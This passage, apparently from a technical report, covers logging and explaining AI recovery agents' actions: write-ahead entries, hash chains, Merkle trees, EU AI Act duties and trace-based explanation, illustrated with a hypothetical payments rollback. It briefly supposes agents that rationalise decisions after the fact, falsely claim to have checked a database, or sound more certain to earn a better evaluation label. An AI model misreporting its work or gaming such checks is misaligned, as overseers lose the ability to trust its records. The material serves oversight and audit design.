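AgentRewind can restore only the agent's working folder. It can't reverse network requests or changes to outside services. In the payments incident, it would record the rollback command and its result, but it couldn't undo the rollback or save the state of the live servers. An operator would have to add queries for the service's version, error rate and database connection limit. If these ran at 02:19 and again at 02:27, the log would show two different connection limits, which would be evidence of a second change that the agent never looked for. However, someone has to choose the queries in advance, and an unfamiliar fault may involve a setting they didn't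 include.

### Traces as nested, timed spans

Many monitoring tools store a trace as a set of spans. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, define a span as a record of one action, with an identifier, a name, a start time, an end time and further details. They give each user request and the agent's response one trace, and link the traces from a conversation with a shared identifier. Spans can sit inside other spans, as in this shortened trace of the payments incident:

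```
invoke_agent payments-agent          02:14:10–02:27:30
  chat                               02:14:10–02:14:18
  execute_tool query_metrics         02:14:18–02:14:21
  ...
  execute_tool rollback_release      02:19:04–02:20:30
    replace copy 1                   02:19:06–02:19:46
    replace copy 2                   02:19:46–02:20:28
  ...
  execute_tool query_metrics         02:27:02–02:27:05
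```

The nesting shows that the two replacements were part of the rollback. The end time shows that the rollback finished about 90 seconds before the connection limit changed at 02:22. If detailed readings show that payments kept failing throughout those 90 seconds, a bug in version 41 becomes a less likely explanation.

The names `invoke_agent`, `chat` and `execute_tool` come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its conventions leave out much of what an explanation log needs unless an operator opts in. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording a tool's arguments and results optional, and recommends against capturing the model's instructions, inputs or outputs by default because they are often large and sensitive. By default, the payments trace would show that `rollback_release` ran for 86 seconds without an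 error, but not which version it installed.

For live systems where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and placing a reference to it in the span. The April 2026 text had yet to define a common way to record those references. It also had no dedicated fields in the tool span for the permission decision or the system's state, so an operator would have to add them.

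The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes for generative AI in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. OpenTelemetry now keeps these conventions in a separate repository, according to its *Moved* notice. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, reports that the repository was still labelled "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August 2026. Each stored trace should therefore include the version of the conventions it follows, so that later readers and programs can interpret its fields.

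Operators also need to check whether their system keeps every trace. Many systems keep only a sample to save money, which works for measuring average response times but could discard the only record of a rollback. The system should keep every trace that contains a recovery action.

### Opening an entry before the action

Suppose the agent's process crashes at 02:19:30, just after sending the rollback command. If the agent writes its log entry only after an action succeeds, the log will contain nothing about the rollback. The restarted agent may find payments still failing and issue the command again. If the command means "go back one version", the service will end up on version 39.

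The recording software should open an entry and save it to permanent storage before the action runs. Databases use the same method, called write-ahead logging, to recover from crashes. The entry initially holds the agent's reasons, the permission decision, the exact command and the expected effect. The software adds the result when the command returns, and closes the entry once a check has shown whether the service recovered.

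| Last item in the log | What may have happened | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | The agent took no action, or the recorder failed | Compare the log with the deployment system's own history |
| Entry opened | The command never ran, ran in part or finished | Check the live version before trying again |
| Result added | The command returned, but nobody knows whether the service recovered | Run the planned check |
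| Entry closed | The check ran and its outcome is on file | Read the outcome |

A missing entry can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. OpenTelemetry describes the same ambiguity in an empty dashboard. An entry opened before the agent acts removes much of the doubt, since it shows that the agent intended to act and where to look for the effects. The software can also send the entry's identifier with the command. If the deployment system stores the identifier, a restarted agent can check whether that particular rollback ran.

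Tracing software usually sends a span to storage only after the span ends, so a crash may destroy the record of the action in progress. The log entry opened for that action therefore has to be recorded independently of the span.

If the software keeps the original entry, the agent also can't change its reasons or its prediction once it knows the outcome. The software can alert an engineer if the entry is still open after the prediction's deadline.

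With this method, if the log's storage fails during the incident, the agent must either act without a record or leave 12 payments a minute failing. An operator should decide in advance what the agent should do in that case. One reasonable policy would let the agent take easily reversible actions while keeping a temporary record on another machine, and require a person's approval for everything else.

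### What the record can't reproduce

A developer can replay a run by playing back the stored responses and results, which reproduces what the agent did. Kohl and colleagues similarly use fixed model responses to make their software tests repeatable. The developer can also send the stored context to the model again, but the model may choose a different action.

Zhuang and colleagues ran each of 656 combinations of task, method and model three times, with the temperature set to zero to minimise randomness. The three runs all succeeded or all failed in only 74.7% of the combinations. The steps probably differed more often than the outcomes, because two runs can succeed by different routes. Some of the variation came from the tools and the timing of file operations, so the figure doesn't measure the model's inconsistency alone.

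Fresh runs can still help if there are enough of them. A developer could send the payments agent's 02:19 context to the same model 20 times. If the model chose a rollback 14 times, the original decision was typical of the agent, and the developer should look for the cause in its instructions or training. If it chose a rollback only once, the decision may have been a fluke. This test requires the exact context and becomes impossible once the provider withdraws that version of the model.

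The log may also contain an incomplete record of the model's reasoning. Some providers return only a summary, or withhold the text and report how many tokens (short pieces of text) the reasoning used. The log should label reasoning as complete, summarised or withheld, so that nobody mistakes a summary for the original. Even the complete text may not give the real cause of a decision, as a later section explains.

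Responsibility is harder to trace when several agents contribute to one action, such as when one diagnoses the fault, another chooses the remedy and a third runs the command. AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* warns that traces often stop at queues, where one component leaves a message for another to collect. Engineers then have to match the separate logs by hand. To avoid this, the software should pass the trace's identifier with every message. The log entry should also record each agent's part in the action. If two agents change the same service at once, an operator can't separate their effects by comparing readings from before and after, and so may prefer to let only one act at a time.

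Storage can grow quickly because each model call usually includes the whole conversation so far. If an agent makes 50 calls and its context grows by 2,000 tokens each time, storing every request in full takes

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens.

Storing each message once, with a list of the messages in each request, takes about 100,000 tokens plus the lists. This loses no evidence as long as the lists record the exact order of the messages and any shortening of them.

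A complete log can conflict with privacy. The payments agent's queries might return customers' names or card details, and a full record would copy them into the log. Zhuang and colleagues leave files that hold passwords and other secrets out of AgentRewind's saved versions, so AgentRewind cannot restore them. But if the agent opens such a file, its contents can still enter the log as a tool result and again in the next request to the model. An operator has to remove secrets from the messages as well as the files, and mark each removal so that an auditor knows the model received something that the log no longer contains.

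## Protecting the record and meeting legal duties

If version 41 turns out to have no bug, the team responsible for the agent might be tempted to change "database not queried" to "database queried" in the log. Access controls make this harder, but an administrator can often bypass them. FINOS therefore distinguishes tamper-resistance, which makes records hard to alter, from tamper-evidence, which lets a third party detect an alteration. A hash chain provides tamper-evidence.

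### How a hash chain works

A hash function H turns a text of any length into a short string called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a small change gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a hash of 64 characters.

In a hash chain, the recorder stores each entry *r*ᵢ with the hash

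*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ),

where ‖ means joining two texts end to end and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every entry before it. The table shows three entries from the payments incident, with invented four-character hashes.

| Entry | Content | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r*₁ | 02:14 Error rate 6% | H(0000 ‖ *r*₁) | a41c |
| *r*₂ | 02:19 Rolled back to version 40, database not queried | H(a41c ‖ *r*₂) | 7e09 |
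| *r*₃ | 02:27 Error rate 0.3% | H(7e09 ‖ *r*₃) | d3b5 |

To verify the log, a program recalculates every hash from the start and compares each with the stored one. If someone changes the second entry to "database queried", the program still gets a41c for the first entry, which matches. For the second, it gets 52fa instead of the stored 7e09, so verification fails there.

The editor could replace the stored 7e09 with 52fa. The second entry would then pass, but the program would calculate the third hash from 52fa and get 18c6 instead of d3b5. To hide the change, the editor would have to recalculate every hash from the altered entry to the end of the log.

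### What the chain misses

A computer can quickly recalculate every hash in even a long log, so anyone who can overwrite the whole log can produce a false version that passes verification.

Deleting the newest entries is even easier. Suppose the errors had returned at 02:40 and the recorder had logged this in a fourth entry. If someone deleted that entry, the other three would still verify, and the log would end with an apparently successful repair.

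The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. The change to the database connection limit at 02:22 doesn't appear in the table, yet all the hashes match. The chain can't show whether an entry was true when the agent wrote it, either. If the agent had falsely written "database queried" at 02:19, the chain would have protected that statement just as it protects a true one. Finding such statements requires comparing the log with the trace, which a later section covers.

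### Signatures, outside copies and Merkle trees

Digital signatures make the log harder to rewrite. The recorder signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. An administrator who controls the storage but not the secret key can't forge a replacement entry, so neither the agent nor the people who manage the storage should have access to that key. Checking signatures won't show that the newest entries are missing, however, because the signatures on the remaining entries stay valid.

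Sending a copy of the latest hash to an outside party, a practice called anchoring, can expose both a rewritten log and a shortened one. If an auditor had received the fourth entry's hash at 02:41, the operator could no longer produce a different history that ended in the same hash. Anchoring protects only the entries made before the copy was sent, so an operator who anchors on the hour could still rewrite the whole payments incident at 02:50. Sending the hash immediately after every recovery action would leave less time for such changes.

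Some operators use a timestamping service, which signs a hash of each log entry together with the current time. If someone rewrites a 02:19 entry the next day, they can't get a timestamp from the night before for the new version. But the service returns the timestamp to the operator, who could delete it along with the entry. Detecting missing entries requires an outside party that keeps the hash.

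Checking one old entry against the latest hash in a chain means working through all the entries that follow it. A Merkle tree makes this quicker. The recorder hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. For the four entries above, the calculation is:

```
a = H(r1)    b = H(r2)    c = H(r3)    d = H(r4)
P = H(a ‖ b)              Q = H(c ‖ d)
root = H(P ‖ Q)
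```

Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to check the rollback entry, *r*₂. The operator supplies *r*₂, *a* and *Q*. The auditor calculates *b* from *r*₂, then *P*, then the root, and compares the result with the copy received earlier.

This proof needs about log₂ *n* hashes for a log with *n* entries, which is two hashes for four entries and 20 for a million. With SHA-256, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. The auditor can check the rollback without reading the other entries, which may contain customers' data. A similarly short proof can show that today's log contains yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

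Detecting unrecorded events and false entries still requires an independent recorder and a comparison with other systems' records. FINOS warns that a log only the operator can produce or vouch for formally meets legal record-keeping requirements but weakens their purpose.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format for AI agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that Sharif submitted as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Sharif hopes it will become a standard, but the IETF hasn't adopted it as one. Version 01 is dated 19 August 2026 and will expire on 19 February 2027 unless Sharif updates it.

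Every record has 12 mandatory fields:

| Fields | For the payments rollback |
|---|---|
| `record_id`, `session_id` | Identifiers for this record and for the agent's run |
| `timestamp` | 02:19:04, with the date and time zone |
| `agent_id`, `agent_version` | The payments agent and its software version |
| `action_type`, `action_detail` | A tool call, with the tool's name and a hash of its arguments |
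| `outcome` | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated |
| `trust_level` | How thoroughly others have verified the agent's identity, from L0 to L4 |
| `record_phase` | Whether the recorder wrote this before, during or after the action |
| `parent_record_id`, `prev_hash` | The previous record's identifier and hash |

The trust levels are separate from the L0 to L4 authority scale that Zhao and colleagues use, so an agent with a fully verified identity may still have no permission to change anything.

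Each record stores the SHA-256 hash of the previous one, so a changed record no longer matches the hash stored in the next. The last record has no successor, so its only protection is an optional signature. Sharif also recommends keeping a hash of the whole session in a separate store that accepts additions but no changes. Ideally, someone other than the agent's operator would run that store.

For high-risk systems, the draft requires one record before any action that changes an outside system and another with the result. A log written only afterwards can't prove that a policy check took place before the action. The draft lets agents with weakly verified identities write their own records, although Sharif acknowledges that such agents could omit or alter them. From L2 upwards, the draft recommends an independent recorder.

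Sharif estimates that hashing and signing take about 2 milliseconds per record, and that getting an outside timestamp adds another 50 to 200 milliseconds. Neither delay would matter much for a rollback that takes 86 seconds.

The format is much less useful for explaining an action. To protect privacy, it excludes raw inputs and outputs and replaces a tool's arguments with a hash. As with OpenTelemetry's default settings, the record alone wouldn't show which version the payments agent had restored. At most, the record includes a hash of the agent's reasoning and a count of the options it rejected. However, when an agent hands a problem to a person, the record must state why, and when a person overrides the agent, the record has a field for the reason.

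An operator can work around this by storing the justification separately, linking it through `record_id` and putting its hash in the optional `reasoning_hash` field before the agent acts. An auditor could then confirm that nobody changed the stated reasons after learning the outcome.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Annex I lists product-safety laws whose products can bring an AI system into this class, and Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Three articles deal with their logs:

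- Article 12, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19, reproduced in DATUREX's *Automatically generated logs*, requires the provider, which supplies the system, to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law provides otherwise.
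- Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to monitor its operation. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company compliance guide, notes that deployers must also keep logs for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the starting dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the original Annex III date as 2 August 2026, so the delay for those systems is 16 months. Sharif's draft came out several weeks after the change but still gives August 2026 as the starting date, so its legal guidance needs checking against the regulation.

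A system in service before the relevant date is exempt from these rules unless its design changes significantly after that date. If it is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Many recovery agents may never fall under these duties. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, but the July regulation's introductory text excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as automation or service efficiency. On that reading, the payments agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that restarts safety controls at a power station could be.

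None of the three articles requires the log to give a reason for an action. Article 12 refers only to events, which must help identify risks, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let deployers monitor its operation. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database, and these don't include reasons. aai-institute's *Record-keeping* also says the Act doesn't specify which data to record. An entry with the rollback's time, command and result could therefore comply without explaining why the agent chose to roll back.

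Article 86 of the Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but it doesn't require the system to log a reason for each action.

FINOS reads Article 12 more strictly. It considers its second-lowest logging tier, which records what happened but not why, insufficient for high-risk systems under Annex III. Such a log might well fail to comply because it omits events that matter to safety, but under the article's wording, omitting reasons isn't a violation in itself.

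*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, also argues that ordinary system logs do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures in such work come from confused roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, and a list of tool calls may not show these causes. This is a good reason to record more, but the paper's view of what Article 12 requires is an interpretation, and regulators have yet to enforce the duty.

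### Standards still in preparation

Technical standards are supposed to spell out the legal requirements in detail. When the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a system following it meets the corresponding requirements. The two relevant standards are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and EN 18229-1, a European standard that builds on it.

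Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and the European text was out for comment, so neither was complete. The German standards body DIN lists the German version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a project rather than a finished standard (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

The earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 comes closer than the Act to describing a recovery log. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German technology association VDE, the draft requires logs to capture the failed operation, any retries and fallbacks, escalation to a person, and the recovery steps. The summary lists no field for why the system chose one fallback over another.

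That draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), does call for justifications in the system's technical documentation, but these explain the criteria for deciding which events to log. A provider could explain why it logs every rollback without explaining any particular rollback.

CEN's European draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines an event to include an expected change that doesn't happen. In the payments incident, the agent predicted that the error rate would fall below 1% by 02:29. If the rate had stayed at 6%, that would have counted as an event, even though nothing in the system had changed. A provider would still have to decide whether the event was relevant enough to log.

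### Automated driving: a legal log with reasons

UN Regulation No. 157 shows how a law can require both events and reasons. It came into force in January 2021 and covers automated lane-keeping systems, which control a car's steering and speed while the driver remains ready to take over. The car must record a list of events, each with its date, a time accurate to within one second and, where the regulation lists reasons for that event, the one that applied. These are some examples:

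| Event | Reason to record |
|---|---|
| The system switches off | The driver used the off switch, steered, braked or accelerated |
| The system asks the driver to take over | A planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver or a system failure, among others |
| An emergency manoeuvre starts | None listed |
| The system starts a manoeuvre to minimise risk, such as stopping the car | None listed |

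The record mainly helps investigators establish whether the driver or the system was in control. An entry of "system failure" explains why the car requested help, but not which part failed. An emergency manoeuvre most resembles an agent's recovery action. The record shows when the manoeuvre started and ended but not what the system had detected, so investigators would need other data, such as sensor recordings, to judge whether it was justified.

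The regulation also requires protection against tampering but lets the manufacturer choose the method. Once storage is full, the system may overwrite the oldest entries first.

An operator could adopt similar reason codes for recovery agents, so that a program can check whether a code is present and an auditor can count how often each one appears. A car's software can set the code directly from the condition that triggered the event, but a language model that chooses "recent release" from a list is still giving a self-report. Where possible, the monitor that raised the alarm and the program that approved the action should supply the codes, and the agent should explain its choice in words.

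### Keeping logs and erasing personal data

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people have their personal data erased in some circumstances. If a customer asks the company to delete their card number from a hash-chained payments log, the deletion would make verification fail, just as a dishonest edit would.

The law doesn't clearly settle every such case. The AI Act's six-month minimum doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise, while the GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data it needs to meet a legal obligation. A company with a high-risk system would therefore have to show that it needed that customer's details in the log, and citing the six-month rule wouldn't be enough. If the payments agent isn't high-risk, the six-month rule doesn't apply, so its operator can't use it to justify keeping the details.

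Six months can also be too short a time to keep logs. Where harm is irreversible, CEN's draft would require a provider to keep them longer, until someone can identify the harm and trace its source. Error rates, commands and software versions usually contain no personal data, so an operator can often keep them for years after removing the customers' details.

The simplest way to make personal data erasable is to store it outside the chain and put only its hash in the log. Deleting the data then leaves the chain intact. But someone who still has the hash can sometimes recover the data by guessing. If they know the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit card number, only a million combinations remain, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in a few seconds to find the match. To prevent this, the recorder should add a long random value to the data before hashing it, and delete that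 value along with the data.

In Sharif's draft, a "tombstone" replaces any record that already contains personal data. The tombstone keeps the record's original identifier, time and hash, and adds the date and reason for the deletion. The next record still contains the original hash, so a verification program can accept the gap.

Tombstones give operators a new way to hide evidence, since they could delete an embarrassing record and cite privacy as the reason. The original hash also doesn't cover the tombstone's text, so someone could later change the stated reason without causing a mismatch. For each deletion, the company should add a separate signed entry to the chain, naming the person who approved it, and anchor that entry outside the company. An auditor could then ask that person why a rollback record had contained a customer's data.

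## How the explanation is written

A complete, tamper-evident trace of the payments incident is still a list of queries, readings and commands, so a program or a person has to write the explanation an engineer reads the next morning. That explanation can draw on the rules behind the action, the agent's own account, the trace, or the results of earlier incidents. Each source supports a different kind of claim, and an explanation misleads when it claims more than its source supports.

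### Explanations from a decision model

When explicit rules choose an action, a program can explain the action by reporting which rule applied. Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposed a general procedure for this, which they call MAB-EX. It adapts the MAPE loop to systems such as cars and factories, where software controls physical equipment:

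1. Monitor: software records sensor readings, commands and earlier explanations.
2. Analyse: it looks for behaviour that needs an explanation, either because someone has asked or because the behaviour is unusual, such as a run of contradictory commands.
3. Build: it compares the recorded events with an explanation model, which links the system's reactions to their possible causes.
4. Explain: it words the result for a particular reader, using a second model of what that reader knows and prefers.

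In one example, roadworks narrow a street and a controller decides which cars may enter. A driver has to stop although the road ahead looks clear. Two conditions in the explanation model are true, so the display shows that other cars are coming through and that a priority vehicle has registered. If the driver asks why there is a priority vehicle, the software searches back through the recorded states for the event that made the condition true, and finds that an emergency vehicle registered with the controller.

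The simplest explanation model is a tree that an expert draws by hand. One for the payments service might look like this:

```
Release rolled back
  error rate above 2%         "Too many payments were failing."
    release under 1 hour old  "The release had just gone live."
  engineer's request          "An engineer asked for the rollback."
```

At 02:19 the first two conditions were true and the third was false, so the program would join the first two sentences.

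The tree is separate from the software that makes the decision, so a true condition in the tree is only a plausible reason for the action. If developers change the rollback rule and forget to update the tree, the explanation will describe the old rule. Blumreiter and colleagues also describe a design that can avoid this problem. Engineers write the system's behaviour as short scenarios, each with a condition, a required response and a sentence of explanation, and the system runs those same scenarios. The explanation is then causally faithful by design, because it gives the condition that produced the action.

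A hand-drawn tree also covers only the events its designers foresaw. If a car makes an emergency manoeuvre in freak weather that isn't in the model, the software cannot explain the manoeuvre until an expert or a learning program adds the case.

Verena Klös, a computer scientist at TU Berlin, proposes storing an explanation with every decision. She describes this "explanation base" in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), a seminar report. Each of her rules has a condition, an action and an expected effect with a deadline. Under a rule for the payments service, the system might roll back a release less than an hour old if errors exceed 2%, with errors expected to fall below 1% within ten minutes.

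For each decision, the base stores the goal the system was failing to meet, the readings at the time, the rule, the expected effect and the actual effect. These records show why a change was necessary, why the system chose this option, what it assumed and what the change achieved.

The system also learns from the difference between expected and actual effects. If rollbacks kept failing whenever database connections ran short, it could replace the general rule with a narrower one. The base would then store the old rule, the new rule and the observations behind the change, so an engineer could see why the system's behavior had changed. Klös considers these entries clear enough for specialists in self-adaptive software, but leaves the production of text that others can read to future work.

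Many adaptive systems have no rule to store. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and the resulting policy is often a neural network that people can't read. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) explains such policies with counterfactuals, which are altered situations where the policy would have acted differently. For a payments policy, a counterfactual that directly answers a contrastive question might be: "If version 41 had been live for three days, the policy would have restarted the service instead."

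The EARL software library offers four ways to find counterfactuals. A test of all four used a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations, where a policy takes 38 values as input and moves up to ten bikes at a time. The test covered 100 situations, selected because the choice of action mattered most in them.

| Method | How it finds a counterfactual | Time for each | Physically possible | Values changed |
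|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | A neural network generates an altered situation | Under 1 ms, after about 16 hours of training | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER-HTS | A tree search tries out sequences of actions | 191 s | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | An evolutionary search looks for different futures | 35 s | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | An evolutionary search looks for different pasts | 71 s | 100% | 59% |

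All four methods produced a counterfactual for 99% of the situations. Some of these counterfactuals were impossible because they broke basic limits, for example by giving a station more bikes than it could hold.

The share of values changed, shown in the last column, is a bigger problem for a log. A counterfactual that changes 69% of the values alters about 26 of the 38, so the reader has to guess which of them mattered. Even the method that changes the fewest values alters about 12. Gajcin and colleagues didn't test whether people found the explanations useful.

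The three RACCER methods also need an environment that can be reset, so that they can try other actions from the same starting point. An operator can't reset a live payments service to its state at 02:14, and would need a realistic simulator instead. The accuracy of an explanation would then depend on how closely the simulator matches the live service.

The wider field has produced few working systems. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, reviewed 105 studies that they gathered in April 2025. Only 24 met their definition of self-explanation, in which a system generates explanations of its own behaviour while it runs. They rated these on a scale from 0 to 5:

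| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no explanation |
| 1 | Holds an explanation that someone can retrieve |
| 2 | Recognises when its behaviour needs explaining, and explains it |
| 3 | Adapts explanations to different groups of readers |
| 4 | Refines explanations in response to questions or feedback |
| 5 | Explains all past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour |

No working system exceeded level 2, and 11 of the 24 studies offered only a concept or theory. MAB-EX is one of those concepts, and it aims for level 4 according to the review's text but level 3 according to its summary table. Beyer and colleagues also found no agreed standard for evaluating explanations, so the levels rank what a system can do, not how good its explanations are.

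Only one of the 24 studies used a language model, which identified phishing links. The review therefore offers little guidance on agents like the one in the payments incident. A decision model can explain the parts of that incident that ran on fixed rules, such as the alarm at 2% and the permission to roll back a recent release, but not why the language model chose to roll back.

### The agent's own account

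The simplest way to explain a language model's choice is to ask the model. The software sends it the current context and a request, such as the nine-field form described earlier, and stores the reply as a self-report. This requires at most one extra model call, and none if the agent adds a few sentences to a call it was already making. The method works for any action, however unusual.

An agent's self-report can include suspicions and rejected options that don't appear in its tool calls, but the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. Blumreiter and colleagues cite earlier research in which a neural network translated a program's situations and actions into the kind of explanation a person would give. These "rationalisations" do not necessarily reflect how the program made its decisions.

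The same concern applies to language models. *HCI-EDM* (2026), a preprint about explaining agents through their past performance, warns that a reader can't easily tell whether an agent's account reflects proven competence or a plausible story. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning that showing the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts, can create an illusion of explainability.

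The timing of the request affects the answer. Suppose the payments agent writes one account before the rollback and another after the errors have stopped:

> 02:18: Errors began eight minutes after version 41 went live. A bug in the release is the likely cause.
>
> 02:28: The rollback removed a bug in version 41.

The agent learned nothing more about the bug between writing the first account and the second. It saw the error rate fall and then stated its suspicion as fact. A model that writes its account afterwards also has no memory of making the decision beyond the text in its context. It reads that text and produces a reason that fits, much as an outsider would.

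The log can include the agent's stated reason for an action if it attributes that reason to the agent. For example, "At 02:18 the agent gave a likely bug in version 41 as its reason for rolling back" is true even if something else drove the decision, whereas "The agent rolled back because it suspected a bug" states a cause that no one has established.

### A separate writer working from the trace

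Vineis and colleagues use a separate program that writes the explanation in six steps, working only from the trace. It first builds a structured report in which every positive finding points to a place in the trace, and a language model then puts the report into words.

1. The program converts the trace into a standard sequence. It sorts each item into one of six types: user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response.
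2. A language model divides the agent's goal into requirements, each small enough to check separately. Some concern content, such as naming the cause of a fault, and others concern form, such as keeping the answer to one sentence.
3. For each step, the model proposes which requirements the agent treated as settled and what evidence the trace held for them. It has to cite the relevant items.
4. Fixed rules reject any proposal that cites a missing item or an item of the wrong type. An optional check also tests whether the cited text really establishes that the agent met the requirement.
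5. Fixed rules compare the agent's behaviour with the evidence and give each requirement a label.
6. A language model writes a short explanation of each step and a summary. Its instructions allow it to mention only what the structured report contains.

The third step relies on two ideas. The first is behavioural commitment, which means that the agent acts as if it has met a requirement. The program infers the commitment at step *t* from the agent's next action:

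β*ₜ*(*r*) = *f*(*a*ₜ₊₁, *r*),

where *r* is the requirement and *a*ₜ₊₁ is the next action. If the agent rolls back version 41, for example, it is behaving as if it has found the cause of the errors. This lets the program detect a commitment that the agent never put into words.

The second idea is the division of evidence by origin. Internal evidence is text from the agent, such as its reflections and the inputs it sends to tools. External evidence comes from the environment, such as tool outputs and error messages. The commitment and both kinds of evidence start as "open" and become "satisfied" only if the program can point to a supporting item in the trace. That gives eight combinations:

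| Agent treats it as settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully Grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self Grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally Grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine Gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed Internal Evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed External Evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed Recognition |

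Vineis and colleagues count the first four as matches between behaviour and evidence, and the last four as mismatches. "Missed External Evidence" could describe the shopping agent that Duan and colleagues studied, which kept switching between two product pages after it had seen that one product met every requirement.

Suppose the payments agent had instructions to find the cause of the errors, rule out a database fault and bring the error rate below 1%. Its final report says that the rollback fixed a bug in version 41. The labels might be as follows:

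| Requirement | Settled? | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Yes, the report blames version 41 | No, the 02:18 note gives only a likely cause | No, the readings show only that errors followed the release | Ungrounded |
| Rule out a database fault | No, the report doesn't mention the database | No | No | Genuine Gap |
| Error rate below 1% | Yes | No | Yes, 0.3% at 02:27 | Externally Grounded |

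The writer could produce an accurate summary from these labels: "The agent reduced the error rate to 0.3%. It reported a bug in version 41 without evidence establishing the cause, and it did not investigate the database." If the agent had falsely claimed to have checked the database, the second label would have been "Ungrounded".

The agent could have received a better first label by sounding more certain, with no additional evidence. If it had written "version 41 has a bug" at 02:18, without "likely", the program could have counted the note as internal evidence and assigned the label "Self Grounded", which counts as a match. Because of this weakness, an operator should treat "Self Grounded" as a warning for claims about causes.

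The labels also depend on the list of requirements. If the instructions had said only "restore the payments service", the list might not have mentioned the database, and then nothing would have flagged the missing query. In their tests, Vineis and colleagues fixed the list at the start, although their framework lets the program add requirements as the agent works. An operator could add standard requirements to every recovery, such as checking for other recent changes.

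#### How well the method worked

The researchers ran the framework on 548 traces of agents answering questions. Three agents each attempted 116 questions from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, which produced 348 traces. The other 200 came from two agents that each answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, where an answer requires combining several facts. One agent, a ReAct agent, alternated between reasoning and using tools. Another, a "plan-and-act" agent, worked in cycles of planning, acting and reflecting. The third agent's traces came from TRAIL, a public collection.

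The framework produced a report and an explanation for every trace. The researchers also gave the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the raw traces and asked it to explain them directly. It failed to produce an explanation for 99 traces, or 18.1%, even after 20 attempts each. This figure doesn't count false explanations. Some of the failures occurred because the trace exceeded the limit of about 250,000 tokens on the free service the researchers used. A model that accepts longer inputs might fail less often.

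To measure faithfulness, human annotators built their own structured reports for 32 of the traces, which came from 12 questions. The score is the share of requirements, counted across all steps, that a program's report got completely right:

| Agent | Traces | Full framework | Report from a single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 12 | 0.904 | 0.075 |
| Plan-and-act | 12 | 0.842 | 0.057 |
| TRAIL | 8 | 0.644 | 0.046 |

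For the last column, the model received the same requirements and the same blank report, but had to fill it in all at once. It failed to produce a report for one of the ReAct traces, so that score covers 11 traces.

The scoring marked a whole item wrong if it had one wrong label or pointer, so a score of 0.075 doesn't mean that 92.5% of the report's statements were false. The gap is still too large for strict scoring alone to explain, and it suggests that most of the benefit comes from working step by step with fixed checks rather than from giving the model a blank form.

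The low TRAIL score may come from the traces, which mostly contain the agent's reasoning and don't show explicit calls to outside tools. If so, the framework should work better on a recovery agent whose software records every tool result. This is a guess based on only eight TRAIL traces.

People also rated the finished explanations. On 26 traces that allowed a comparison, they found the framework's explanation more faithful than the directly written one in 20 cases and equally faithful in six. They judged 73% of the direct explanations acceptably complete but gave 46% the lowest grade for faithfulness. Because the direct explanations often seemed thorough, an engineer without the trace would have had little reason to doubt them.

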